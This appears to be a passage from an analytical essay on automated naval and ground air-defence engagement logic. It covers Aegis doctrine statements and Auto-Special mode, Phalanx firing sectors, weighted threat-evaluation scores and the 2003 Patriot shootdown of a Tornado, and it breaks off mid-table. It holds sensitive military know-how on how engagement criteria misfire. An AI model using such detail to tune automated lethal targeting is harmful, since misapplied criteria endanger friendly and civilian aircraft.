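Some doctrine statements direct the radar, while others apply identity labels or govern engagement. According to Montgomery, crews obtain the characteristics of likely threats before a deployment and write general and threat-specific statements that set the sectors on which the radar concentrates. The Ship Self-Defense System also has separate identification and engagement statements. *Ship Self-Defense System Architecture* (Norcutt, 2001) describes it as the automated combat system for ships without Aegis.

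Identification statements don't fire weapons, but they can change who gets shot at. In an invented example, one statement labels as hostile any low, inbound air track that gives no IFF reply, and another engages hostile tracks within 25 kilometres. Together, they would engage a low, inbound aircraft with a broken transponder once it came within that range. A reviewer who reads only the engagement statement would miss this, because a rule that engages only hostile tracks looks safe under weapons tight. The identification statement sets how much evidence makes a track hostile, which is an ROE decision.

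Commanders also wanted to pass doctrine between ships. Phillips's 1981 list of requirements for coordinating air defence across a battle group included data links that carry doctrine as well as tracks and commands, and ships that respond to "force doctrine". A crew would then have to fit its own doctrine statements to the group commander's.

### From manual to Auto-Special

Scharre describes four engagement settings. A ship uses the manual setting when no weapons doctrine is active, and the other three are types of doctrine that the captain can activate. SM stands for Standard Missile, the ship's main air-defence interceptor.

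| Setting | What the system does | What a person must do | How people prevent a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the object and supports the operators | Select the track, work through the engagement and order fire | Give no order |
| Semi-Auto | Produces part of the firing solution | Complete the engagement and decide to fire | Withhold the decision |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Take a positive action before firing | Withhold the action |
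| Auto-Special | Fires on tracks that meet the statement's conditions | Nothing further, once the weapons are live | Intervene before launch |

The name "Auto SM" is misleading because a person must still act before the missile launches. Scharre does not specify which steps Auto SM automates but Semi-Auto leaves to the crew. In Auto-Special, the captain makes the firing decision in advance by activating the doctrine statement, and the crew can then only stop individual engagements.

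All four settings also depend on the Fire Inhibit Switch, a keyed hardware cutout. No launch voltage can reach the weapons when the key is removed, or when it is inserted and the light is red. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and makes the weapons live. In the demonstration, the tactical action officer kept the key at red while Auto-Special was active, turned it to green when Galluch gave the order, and turned it back after the launch.

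The key cannot recall a missile that has left the ship, but the crew can abort it with a command, which Scharre saw them use after an Auto-Special launch. The simulated interceptor disappeared from the display a few seconds after the operator pressed the button. In the earlier example of a sea-skimming missile, the interceptor flew for 11 seconds. If the abort took four seconds to work, the crew would have seven seconds to notice a mistake and react.

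In the same demonstration, a manual engagement took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. Auto-Special fired within what Scharre calls a handful of heartbeats. Galluch considers manual control adequate against one or two missiles but is concerned about a raid from several directions while the watch of ten or twelve people is also directing fighters and fighting small boats.

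Suppose that a team takes 50 seconds for a manual engagement and 20 in Semi-Auto (invented figures, but in line with the demonstration). Eight missiles appear together at 25 kilometres, flying at 300 metres a second. In manual, the team launches against one of them after 50 seconds, and the rest arrive before it can finish a second engagement. In Semi-Auto, it launches at 20, 40, 60 and 80 seconds, when the missiles are 19, 13, 7 and 1 kilometres away. Most of the raid therefore goes unopposed unless several teams work in parallel or the system fires by itself.

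A crew can write separate statements for different threats, such as one that uses Auto SM against aircraft and another that uses Auto-Special against cruise missiles. This is the closest match in the public accounts to the escort rule tested below.

### Where the accounts differ

Montgomery agrees that Aegis can select a weapon and launch without human intervention, but she writes that the Navy always keeps a person in the process. The doctrine statements and the Fire Inhibit Switch both include a deliberate human break before firing, which in her view makes Aegis semi-autonomous in practice. Scharre puts Auto-Special in a different class, in which the human supervises and may intervene. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) also classes Aegis as a human-supervised autonomous system.

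The position of the key explains much of this disagreement. If an officer turns it to green for each shot and back to red afterwards, as in the demonstration, every launch needs a human action even in Auto-Special. Montgomery's description fits this peacetime practice. In a raid by eight missiles, the officer would probably have to leave the key at green, and the system could then fire at the second and later missiles without further human action. Scharre's description fits this kind of emergency, for which the mode exists.

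Accounts also differ on how well crews understand their own doctrine statements. Galluch told Scharre that his crew had tested how its statements overlapped. Montgomery reports that operators distrust the system partly because they do not understand how the statements interact in its logic. She cites only one interview, with a former air defence instructor at the Navy's surface warfare school, which is weak evidence about the whole fleet. Still, an instructor sees officers from many ships, while Galluch was describing how he would prepare his own crew.

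The manual specification uses other names, requiring writers to describe manual, semiautomatic and automatic threat-to-weapon pairing, its term for weapon assignment. Its "automatic" does not mean Auto-Special, because a ship could pair threats with weapons automatically and still require a person to fire.

No general Pentagon rule requires a person to approve each shot. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons demands "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a captain might satisfy by writing and activating a narrow doctrine statement. Montgomery reads the directive as requiring a person in or on the loop, but CNAS disputes this, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the requirement a myth. If a navy wants a person to approve each shot, it has to put that in its own orders and settings.

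### Switching statements on and off

Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, though the captain may delegate this authority in writing to the tactical action officer. A crew that has built and tested its statements can activate them in seconds, one at a time or in packages. Galluch groups his statements for a mass attack so that a single button activates them all. "Non-saturation" doctrine is for situations when the crew has time to evaluate each track.

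A captain can also leave every weapons statement inactive. Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months with the statements ready but inactive. This prevents a badly written statement from causing the ship to fire, but it also leaves the ship without the protection of a good one in a surprise attack. Montgomery opens her paper with a fictional destroyer in the South China Sea that has Aegis set to require operator permission. By the time the crew sounds the alarm, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds away. The story illustrates her argument but doesn't show how often this would happen.

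CNAS emphasises quick reversion to human control when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. For a captain, this could mean deactivating an Auto-Special statement while the carrier recovers its jets and reactivating it afterwards. Deactivation prevents new automatic engagements under that statement, but an interceptor already in flight would still need the abort command.

### An invented statement and four tracks

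Suppose a cruiser is escorting an aircraft carrier 5 kilometres away, and its ROE include the rule "engage inbound anti-ship missiles; never engage aircraft automatically". An officer might write the following statement, whose wording and numbers are all invented.

> Engage any air track in Auto-Special with two interceptors if it is within 25 kilometres of this ship, below 100 metres, faster than 200 metres a second, and on a course that will pass within 6 kilometres of this ship, and has neither a valid IFF reply nor a friendly label.

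The limit of 6 kilometres is there to protect the carrier. A missile 25 kilometres from the cruiser and aimed at the carrier may be flying 11.3 degrees off the direct line to the cruiser. It would then pass the cruiser at

25 km × sin 11.3° ≈ 4.9 km.

A limit of 2 kilometres would protect the cruiser but not the carrier. The wider limit also applies to everything else that flies towards the carrier, including its own jets.

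| Track | Height and speed | IFF and label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile aimed at the carrier | 5 m, 300 m/s | No reply, unknown | Fires, as intended |
| Airliner passing overhead | 11,000 m, 250 m/s | Civil code, civil label | Does not fire, as intended |
| Missile that will dive on the carrier | 12,000 m, 900 m/s | No reply, unknown | Does not fire, although the rule permits it |
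| Friendly jet returning to the carrier | 80 m, 260 m/s | Transponder failed, unknown | Fires, against the rule |

The airliner's transponder and the height condition both protect it, so it would still be excluded if the transponder failed. The height condition also excludes the diving missile from automatic engagement. If the radar detects the missile at 100 kilometres, the crew has about 111 seconds to deal with it in another mode. A second statement for high, fast tracks would allow the system to engage it automatically.

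The friendly jet meets every condition. It is low, fast and heading for the carrier. Only an IFF reply or a friendly label could still protect it, and it has neither. A working transponder would have sent the reply, and an operator could have added the label by matching the track to the jet's Link 16 position report in time. Ships can shoot down friendly jets even with people at the consoles, as the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* did to a US Navy F/A-18 in December 2024.

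The system would also fire automatically on an enemy attack aircraft flying the same path. The ROE might well permit the engagement, but the escort rule forbids the system to carry it out automatically. The IFF and identity conditions prevent fire on friends and on airliners with working transponders, but they don't enforce the ban on engaging aircraft automatically. That ban depends entirely on the height and speed conditions, which are meant to identify missiles but which an aircraft on this path would also meet.

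Other clauses only save time or effort. The range limit keeps the system from working on distant tracks, and setting the number of interceptors in advance saves the crew from having to decide it during the attack. The officer could change either clause without changing what the system counts as a missile.

Tightening the proxies is of limited help in separating the jet from the missile. Raising the minimum speed to 350 metres a second would exclude the jet, but also the sea-skimming missile. Lowering the ceiling works only at shorter ranges, even though the missile flies at 5 metres and the jet at 80. If the radar's elevation angle is wrong by 0.1 degrees, the measured height at 25 kilometres is wrong by about 44 metres, so the missile could appear at 49 metres and the jet at 36. At 15 kilometres the error shrinks to 26 metres, and a ceiling of 40 metres would separate the two. But the missile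 takes another 33 seconds to get that close, which leaves only about six seconds to launch in time for an interception at 10 kilometres. The ceiling might also fail to exclude a jet flying at 30 metres.

A better repair is to change the response:

> If a track meets the height, speed, course and IFF conditions and an operator has labelled it an anti-ship missile, engage it in Auto-Special. If it meets them without that label, prepare the engagement in Auto SM and wait for a person.

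Legal compliance now depends on the label and the response. The system prepares an engagement against the jet but does not fire unless somebody acts. Height and speed mainly serve to alert the crew to likely missiles, with much of the work already done. The drawback is that until an operator labels a real missile, the system will not fire at it unless somebody acts.

The repair fails if an identification statement assigns the missile label based on the same height and speed. The jet would get the label automatically, and the system would fire on it under the first sentence. Somebody therefore has to check where each label comes from. People can also mislabel aircraft, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did when they mistook an airliner for a fighter.

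### When two statements apply

The officer might instead keep the original statement and add another for the jets' route home:

> For any air track in the carrier's return corridor: do not engage automatically.

A jet in the corridor now matches two active statements with opposite responses, and whether it survives depends on which one prevails. Scharre reports that crews test overlaps to make sure they get the defence they expect, but neither he nor Montgomery says how Aegis ranks conflicting statements. The possibilities below are general ways to resolve such a conflict.

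| Ranking rule | Friendly jet in the corridor | Enemy missile in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction prevails | System holds fire | System holds fire |
| The more automatic response prevails | System fires | System fires |
| The statement activated last prevails | Depends on the order of activation | Depends on the order of activation |

If the restriction takes priority, the system follows the rule against engaging aircraft inside the corridor, but an enemy who learns the route can send missiles down it. Ranking statements by time of activation is the hardest to supervise, because the same statements can behave differently on two days if someone activates them in a different order.

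The general effect is easier to see with sets. Let A₁, A₂ and so on be the sets of tracks that each active Auto-Special statement would engage by itself, and N the set that all active restrictions exclude. If restrictions always prevail, the system will automatically engage

S = (A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ ...) \ N,

which means every track that matches at least one firing statement and no restriction. As with Sanders's policies, an extra condition inside a firing statement can only shrink S. Adding another firing statement can only enlarge it, so one careless statement can put S outside the ROE however carefully the crew wrote the others.

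The number of possible interactions also grows quickly. Twelve statements form 66 pairs, and a captain who can switch each statement on or off separately has 4,095 combinations with at least one active. If the crew groups the statements into three packages and activates only whole packages, seven combinations remain. Galluch's single button therefore reduces testing as well as saving time, provided that nobody activates an individual statement alongside the package.

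Statements on different ships can also overlap. Two cruisers might each have a statement that assigns two interceptors to any missile aimed at the carrier. Unless one ship's system accounts for the other's engagement, they fire four interceptors at one missile. Phillips's requirements included reports of engagement status as well as shared doctrine, and a group commander would need both to prevent this.

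### Phalanx

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) groups the Phalanx gun with Aegis and Patriot as weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun for the last stage of a ship's defence. A missile flying at 300 metres a second is five seconds away at 1.5 kilometres, so there is little time to judge what it is. The crew therefore controls the gun mainly through two coarse settings, its mode and its firing sector.

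The mode determines whether the gun waits for an operator, and the Ship Self-Defense System offers a similar choice across several weapons. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a page from a Navy training manual, describes that system's display, which recommends engagements to operators, and its automatic mode, which can fire weapons, jam radars and launch decoys.

A firing sector limits the directions in which the gun may shoot. The Navy's manual specification requires writers to describe "non-firing and unclear zones" for the weapons they apply to. A zone that keeps the gun from hitting the ship's own structure can stay fixed, but one that protects a neighbouring ship has to move with that ship. If the neighbour starts 2 kilometres away and moves across the line of sight at 8 metres a second, its bearing changes by about 50 degrees in five minutes.

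A sector limits where the gun can shoot but does not identify targets. It can protect a carrier on a known bearing, but not a friendly jet that crosses an open sector. Crews must therefore keep jets away from the gun's approaches or take the gun out of automatic mode while jets are near. It is unclear whether the Fire Inhibit Switch would help. Scharre writes that the key must be in place for any of the ship's weapons to fire, while Montgomery describes a switch that enables and disables the vertical missile launchers. If her narrower description is right, turning the key to red would not stop a Phalanx.

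## Setting weights and thresholds in threat evaluation

A doctrine statement either matches a track or doesn't, so it can't rank the tracks that match. If several match and the crew can't deal with them all at once, a person or a program has to choose the order. Threat evaluation and weapon assignment software sorts the tracks by a threat score and proposes a weapon for each. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) reviews both functions and reports little published work on land-based systems, partly because developers keep the inner workings secret. Most of the public methods come from universities, defence laboratories and patents.

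The order of the threat list matters because simple assignment software works down the list and gives each track the best weapon still available. In an invented example, interceptor X has a 90 percent chance of destroying track 1 and an 80 percent chance of destroying track 2, while interceptor Y's chances are 80 and 20 percent. If track 1 is first on the list, it gets X and track 2 gets Y, for an expected 1.1 kills. If track 2 is first, it gets X and track 1 gets Y, for an expected 1.6 kills. Software that considers all the tracks together can find the better pairing in either case, but it needs more computation.

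### Cues and scales

*An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* (Hammond, 2017), written for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, sorts the usual cues into three classes. Capability covers the type of aircraft or missile, its weapons and their range. Proximity covers distance and time. Intent relies on behavioural proxies, such as heading, manoeuvres, the response to an IFF query and the use of fire control radar.

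A common measure of proximity is "time before hit". It adds the time a track needs to reach its closest point of approach to the time it would then need to turn and fly straight at the ship. An aircraft at 250 metres a second whose closest point lies 50 kilometres ahead of it and 10 kilometres from the ship has a time before hit of

50,000 ÷ 250 + 10,000 ÷ 250 = 240 seconds.

*Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) suggests a worst-case alternative, which assumes that the aircraft immediately turns towards the defended asset as tightly as it can and flies there at full speed. This gives a shorter time to the asset for an aircraft that is only passing, so more passing traffic looks urgent.

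Software has to put such measurements on a common scale before it can combine them. Roux and van Vuuren warn that military models often add or subtract quantities in different units, which produces meaningless totals. The usual remedy is to convert each cue to a number between 0 and 1. To score a time of t seconds, an engineer might choose 600 seconds as the point where concern begins and use 1 − t/600, so that 240 seconds scores 0.6. For heading, Roux and van Vuuren use the cosine of the angle between the aircraft's course and the direct line to the asset, and score anything flying away as 0. An aircraft 10 degrees off the direct line scores 0.98 at any distance. From 100 kilometres out, it would pass 17 kilometres from the asset, so a cue based on passing distance would rate it much lower.

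### The weighted sum

The simplest way to combine three scaled cues is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃,

where each x is a cue, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. In the following example, all the numbers are invented. The cues are closing speed (divided by 300 metres a second), nearness (1 minus the distance divided by 100 kilometres) and lack of identification. The last is 1.0 for a track with no IFF reply and no flight plan, 0.2 for one with a valid civil code but no matching flight plan, and 0 for one with both.

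Track A closes at 120 metres a second from 10 kilometres and is unidentified, so its cues for speed, range and identity are (0.4, 0.9, 1.0). Track B closes at 270 metres a second from 50 kilometres and transmits a civil code, so its cues are (0.9, 0.5, 0.2). The system recommends engagement when V reaches 0.65.

| Weights for speed, nearness, lack of identification | Track A | Track B | Qualifies at 0.65 |
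|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.64 | A only |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.71 | B only |

Moving one tenth of the weight from identification to speed reverses the ranking and changes which track qualifies. A smaller shift can also change the outcome. With the weight on nearness fixed at 0.3, B starts to qualify once the weight on identification falls to about 0.186, and A still qualifies until that weight falls below about 0.167. No expert could defend a choice between 0.16 and 0.19 from experience, yet that choice determines which aircraft the system recommends engaging.

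Ranking threats by time to impact would put A first, because A is 83 seconds away and B is 185. In *Heterogeneous Defensive Naval Weapon Assignment to Swarming Threats in Real-Time*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Laird (2016) reports that current shipboard systems generally rank threats this way. The method needs no weights, but it ignores identification.

The scales affect the result as much as the weights do. Suppose an engineer raises the top of the speed scale from 300 to 600 metres a second so that the software can distinguish fast missiles from very fast ones. The speed cues halve, to 0.2 for A and 0.45 for B. With weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), A now scores 0.49 and B 0.44, so A ranks first and neither qualifies. The weights and threshold are the same as before, so a reviewer who sees only the list of weights would miss the change.

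Threat evaluation uses further weights when a battery defends several assets. Roux and van Vuuren give each asset a priority, make the priorities add up to 1, and use them to average a track's threat values. If an airfield has priority 0.7 and a bridge 0.3, an aircraft that scores 0.9 against the bridge and 0.1 against the airfield gets 0.34 overall. One that scores 0.5 against both gets 0.50. The first aircraft has the clearer target but ranks lower because the bridge has a lower priority. Commanders may want this ranking when interceptors are scarce, but they should know that the averaging produces it.

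### Flags, networks and evidence

Flat rules don't use weights. In one of Hammond's examples, a track that has no flight plan and makes no evasive manoeuvre gets threat level 3. Such a rule is easy to read and check against the ROE, and a high speed can't compensate for a failed condition. Hammond considers flat rules inadequate for all but simple assessments, because each condition must be judged true or false even though sensor data is uncertain and sometimes missing. A weighted sum has a similar weakness at its threshold, where scores of 0.649 and 0.651 lead to different responses.

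Roux and van Vuuren designed a South African decision aid that uses both approaches. At its simplest level, yes-or-no flags draw the operator's attention to a track. Some flags are relative, such as one raised when an aircraft's speed moves outside a band around its own average. Others, which they adapted from a set of ROE, are absolute, such as those for entering a prohibited zone without authorisation, leaving a safety lane or using electronic countermeasures. Because the rules enter this design as separate alerts, nobody has to decide how many points an airspace violation is worth.

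The middle level scores tracks by time, heading and passing distance, as described above. The most advanced level estimates the probability that an aircraft will destroy an asset. Apart from summing over different aircraft, weapons and attack techniques, it multiplies the chance of an attack by the chance of a hit and the chance that a hit destroys the asset. The chance of an attack includes the probability that the aircraft is hostile. If that probability is zero, the threat value is zero, however fast and close the aircraft is. If it is small but not zero, the other factors can outweigh it. An aircraft with a 10 percent chance of being hostile that is certain to succeed if hostile scores 0.10, which ranks it above one with a 90 percent chance of being hostile and a 10 percent chance of success, which scores 0.09. The model also needs detailed knowledge of the enemy's weapons and tactics,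 so Roux and van Vuuren would run it in the background until it begins to recognise behaviour.

In Turkey, Ünver and Gürbüz (2019), in *Threat Evaluation In Air Defense Systems Using Analytic Network Process*, kept numerical weights but derived them from a network of influences among cues. A heavy weapon load, for instance, shortens an aircraft's range. Experts judge the strength of each influence, and the software multiplies the resulting matrix by itself until the weights stop changing. Speed received a weight of 0.19, weapons carried 0.14, altitude 0.13, country of origin 0.12, fire control radar 0.034 and countermeasures 0.010.

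These weights may be sensible for ranking danger, but they would be poor guides to hostile intent. Under ROE, a fire control radar locking on to a ship can be strong evidence of that intent, yet it has less than a fifth of the weight given to speed. Ünver and Gürbüz also use the radar in an earlier test of intent, so their method doesn't rely on the small weight alone.

Hammond prefers evidence theory, also known as Dempster-Shafer theory, which represents ignorance separately from doubt. An ordinary probability model can't distinguish even odds based on good evidence from even odds based on none. Suppose an officer is between 70 and 90 percent confident that an aircraft with an active fire control radar will launch a weapon. Hammond assigns 0.7 of the belief to a launch and 0.1 to no launch, and leaves 0.2 uncommitted.

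For track A, the weighted sum scores the missing identification 1.0, the same as proof of hostility, whereas evidence theory could leave much of that belief uncommitted. But a threshold still has to be applied to one number, and Hammond's method eventually converts beliefs to probabilities. If the conversion splits the uncommitted 0.2 evenly, the launch gets a probability of 0.8 and passes a threshold of 0.75, although the evidence directly supports only 0.7. The mathematics is also harder to explain than a weighted sum to a commander who has to approve the settings.

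### Asking experts for weights

Designers cannot measure the correct weight of a cue, so they ask people to judge it. Ünver and Gürbüz use pairwise comparison, in which an expert takes two cues at a time and says how much more important one is than the other. Suppose an expert judges speed to be twice as important as nearness, nearness three times as important as identification, and speed six times as important as identification. These judgments are consistent, since 2 × 3 = 6, and they give weights of 0.6 for speed, 0.3 for nearness and 0.1 for identification.

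People are rarely so consistent. Suppose the expert gives the first two answers but says that speed is only 2.5 times as important as identification. Averaging the normalised columns of the comparison table, as Ünver and Gürbüz do, gives weights of about 0.50, 0.34 and 0.15. These answers would pass the method's consistency check, because their consistency ratio of about 0.07 is below the customary limit of 0.1. Track A would then score 0.664 and track B 0.655, so both would qualify. The check can detect gross contradictions, but it can't show whether consistent answers are right.

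Experts may also disagree with one another. *A multiobjective approach towards weapon assignment in a ground-based air defence environment* (Lötter, Nieuwoudt and van Vuuren, 2013) describes the Delphi method. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until they agree. The study's own experts were too scattered for a workshop, so they were sent a questionnaire built around one air-defence scenario. At each stage, they chose one of three weapons to fire, or none, and explained why.

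The explanations yielded fourteen factors, including hit probability, reaction time, ammunition cost and weather. None concerned identification or a legal limit. The questions asked about weapons against aircraft already accepted as threats, so the omission does not show that the officers ignored the law. But an engineer who treated the factors as a complete list of what matters in an engagement would leave the ROE out of the software.

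Researchers can also study how operators judge tracks in practice. Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* builds a model of threat assessment from a series of studies of US Navy practice. Such a model may reflect working judgement better than a questionnaire does, but it can also reproduce the operators' mistakes.

### What the published tests checked

Ünver and Gürbüz tested their weights on one scenario with ten tracks and a single defended asset. They drew up the scenario with field experts but generated many of the inputs at random, including speed, altitude and times of approach. The method ranked a bomber with a heavy weapon load first and two commercial aircraft last. This order is plausible, but one scenario without a known correct answer can't validate thirteen weights. They acknowledge that the method relies heavily on expert judgement and that political climate, one of its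 factors, changes quickly.

*Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence* (Starý, Marek and Bilinová, 2026) reports a larger test of a weighted sum, run at the Czech University of Defence. This sum scores pairs of weapons and targets rather than the danger of tracks, based on the probability of interception, the time remaining and cost efficiency. The "balanced" profile uses weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the "aggressive" one (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the same two sets as in the example of tracks A and B. Moving a tenth of the weight from one criterion to another is thus a realistic difference between two named options that a commander might choose from a menu.

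Starý and colleagues compared the weighted sum with a closest-threat-first rule in 150 simulated raids per profile, each with 20 threats and 15 defending weapons. With the weighted sum, expected kills in the balanced profile rose from 5.9 to 6.5. Total utility rose by 29 percent, but this is weaker evidence because utility is the weighted sum that the method tries to maximise. They describe their preliminary checks as verification that the program computes what they intended, not as validation against operational firing data. The raids also contained no airliners or friendly aircraft, so the results can't be used to assess compliance with ROE.

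### Prohibitions in a weighted sum

A weighted sum lets a strong cue make up for a weak one. This is useful for ranking danger, since a very fast missile may deserve attention even when it is far away. Legal prohibitions can't be traded off in this way. If the ROE forbid firing on civil aircraft that aren't attacking, high speed doesn't make an airliner a lawful target.

The two sets of weights in the example trade identification against closing speed at rates that nobody who drafted the ROE would have agreed to. With (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the entire difference between a fully identified track and an unidentified one counts for 0.1, the same as an extra 50 metres a second of closing speed. With (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), it counts for as much as an extra 120 metres a second.

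Suppose someone finds track B's flight plan, so its score for lack of identification falls from 0.2 to 0. Under the weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), B still scores 0.69 and qualifies, so the system recommends engaging it despite having all the possible evidence that B is an airliner.

Increasing the weight on identification, w₃, doesn't solve this, because it protects identified aircraft but makes the system more likely to recommend fire on unidentified ones. A fully identified track can score at most 1 − w₃, so w₃ would have to exceed 0.35 to keep every such track below 0.65. With weights of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), no identified airliner could qualify, but an unidentified aircraft closing at only 120 metres a second from 50 kilometres would score 0.67. A small plane with a broken transponder could meet that description.

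The better remedy is a separate yes-or-no test before scoring:

recommend only if the ROE test gives "yes" and V ≥ 0.65.

Track B fails the test because of its civil code, regardless of its speed. Track A, which is unidentified, passes under weapons free but fails under weapons tight. The weights no longer affect whether an engagement is lawful, so a commander can switch between "balanced" and "aggressive" profiles without changing what the ROE permit.

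Designers already treat physical limits this way. Starý and colleagues exclude any pairing in which the interceptor would arrive too late, and Laird's program screens out weapons that can't reach the target or don't suit it before it calculates a reward. In both cases, a high threat value can't outweigh a physical limit.

### When the test's input is wrong

An identification error has a larger effect in a separate yes-or-no test than in a weighted sum. With weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a false civil code can lower an attacker's score by at most 0.1, whereas in the separate test it removes the attacker from the list. If track B were an enemy aircraft using a copied code, it would never produce a recommendation, despite its score of 0.71.

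The opposite error occurs in the Turkish scenario. Before scoring, Ünver and Gürbüz ask yes-or-no questions about heading, flight plan, type of aircraft, fire control radar and countermeasures. Two commercial aircraft fly towards the defended asset without known flight plans. Their radars are off, they use no countermeasures, and their listed weapon load is zero. The missing flight plans outweigh this evidence, so the test marks both aircraft as hostile and they enter the target list with the fighters and bombers.

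Some of the damage can be avoided if the software keeps scoring tracks that fail the ROE test and shows them to the crew with the reason for the failure. An officer can then notice a "civil" aircraft that has turned and dived, and either correct the identification or invoke self-defence, which has to remain available outside the test. A designer can also require two independent sources before a track counts as civil. This makes a copied code less useful to an enemy, but it removes protection from an airliner whose flight plan is missing.

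### Danger and permission to fire

A threat value ranks tracks for attention but doesn't show that any of them is a lawful target. With relative scores, a fixed threshold makes no sense, because the top track may not even be dangerous. Ünver and Gürbüz report one version of their scores divided by the highest, which gives the leading bomber 1.00 and the two commercial aircraft 0.42 and 0.37. If the military aircraft left and the software divided by the highest remaining score, one commercial aircraft would get 1.00 and the other 0.88, although neither had changed course or speed.

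Excluding friendly aircraft from the threat list doesn't make every remaining track a permitted target. In the system that Lötter and colleagues describe, the evaluation software considers tracks classified as hostile or unknown. Under weapons tight, the crew still may not fire on an unknown track at the top of the list, but they need to see it so that they can query the aircraft or identify it by other means.

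*Knowledge based automatic threat evaluation and weapon assignment*, a patent by Barnes held by Raytheon, shows how a weapon recommendation can lead to a launch. In the traditional design that Barnes describes, a threat index above a threshold triggers a trial calculation of whether a weapon can intercept the track, and the operator receives a recommendation. Barnes's design instead starts the calculation when a hostile track enters a defensive zone. If the system recommends a surface-to-air missile while in automatic missile mode, it creates a pending engagement and sends the command to fire after a delay unless an operator intervenes.

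In Roux and van Vuuren's design, an operator must confirm or order each engagement. A low threshold is reasonable there, since a false alarm takes some of the operator's attention. If a crew used the same threshold to start automatic engagements, each false alarm could lead to a launch unless someone stopped it in time. The system would also have to repeat the ROE test at the end of the delay before launch, because an IFF reply might arrive a few seconds after the system first proposed the shot.

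## Fitting engagement criteria to a theatre

When a ship or battery moves to a new theatre, its program code stays the same but many of its settings become wrong. The enemy has different weapons, friendly aircraft fly different routes with different codes, and airliners or a neutral border may be close by. The ROE can change too. Montgomery recalls that from 2008 to 2011 the US Navy's ROE in the 5th Fleet's area, which includes the Persian Gulf, were called "disciplined restraint". Iranian speedboats often harassed American ships there. A setting that labelled every fast, approaching boat hostile might suit a war at sea, but in the Gulf it would have labelled many boats that crews were not supposed to fire on.

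The best public evidence on badly fitted settings comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within eleven days, and an American F-16 attacked a Patriot radar between the two shootdowns.

### From local facts to stored values

A planner has to turn each local fact into something the software can compare with a track. All the values in this table are invented.

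| Local fact | Possible stored value | Result of keeping the old value |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | Speed, height and dive angle for each type | The system looks for missiles the enemy doesn't own and may miss those it does |
| Friendly routes | A corridor 10 km wide, from 5,000 to 6,000 m, open from 2200 to 0400 | Returning aircraft appear to be off-route |
| IFF codes | Code 42, valid for 24 hours from midnight Greenwich time | Friendly aircraft give the "wrong" reply |
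| Civil traffic | Airway centrelines, widths and heights, plus flight plans | Airliners lose one proof that they are civil |
| Defended assets | A position, radius and priority for each | The system ignores a missile falling on a new camp |
| Borders | A list of coordinates | An interception takes place over neutral territory |
| Partner forces | Their aircraft types, data links and IFF modes | An ally's aircraft stays "unknown" |

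The first row depends on intelligence about the enemy. *ATP 3-01.16*, a US military manual on assessing air and missile threats, has separate templates for ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, drones and anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's own signals. Keeping the types separate also matters in software. Suppose one missile flies at 700 to 1,000 metres a second between 8,000 and 15,000 metres, and another at 200 to 300 metres a second below 3,000 metres. If an engineer stores only the overall lowest and highest values, the criteria cover anything flying at 200 to 1,000 metres a second between the ground and 15,000 metres. An aircraft at 230 metres a second and 5,500 metres would meet them, although neither missile flies at that speed and height. Storing the two types separately excludes the aircraft. If the enemy has only the fast type, the planner can delete the slow one, which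 raises the minimum speed to 700 metres a second, a speed few aircraft reach.

Defended assets determine which ballistic missiles a battery does not engage. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Patriot interceptors destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 2003, and crews did not fire at another six because of where they were predicted to land. The radius stored for each asset needs a margin for error in that prediction. If a camp has a radius of 5 kilometres and the prediction may be wrong by 2 kilometres, the planner needs a circle with a radius of 7 kilometres. The larger circle covers nearly twice the area, so the battery will fire more interceptors at missiles that would have missed the camp.

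Borders need a different kind of margin, in which the condition tests the predicted point of interception rather than the aircraft's present position. An aircraft 5 kilometres short of a border, flying towards it at 250 metres a second, will cross in 20 seconds, so an interceptor that takes 30 seconds to reach it will meet it on the far side. The engagement zones in *JP 3-01*, the Joint Chiefs' doctrine on countering air and missile threats, need the same test. The definitions of those zones now provide for ballistic missiles.

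IFF codes are simple values, but they change often and every unit needs them. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted up to 40 American Patriot fire units in the Iraq war and 22 from four coalition nations. If each of the 62 had a 99 percent chance (an invented figure) of loading a new code correctly, the chance that all of them would is 0.99⁶², or about 54 percent, so at least one unit would be unable to recognise the current code after nearly half of all code changes.

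### The Tornado shootdown

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710, killing its pilot and navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base and was at 17,938 feet, about 5,470 metres.

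The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and received no reply, and the track met all the criteria for that type of missile. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

The RAF board had access to the wreckage, the Tornado's data recorder, and British and American witness statements. The American task force examined Patriot's performance in the whole campaign, and its full report remains secret, so its public summary is less useful for understanding this one engagement.

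| Subject | RAF board, in the Ministry of Defence summary | Defense Science Board task force, in its public summary |
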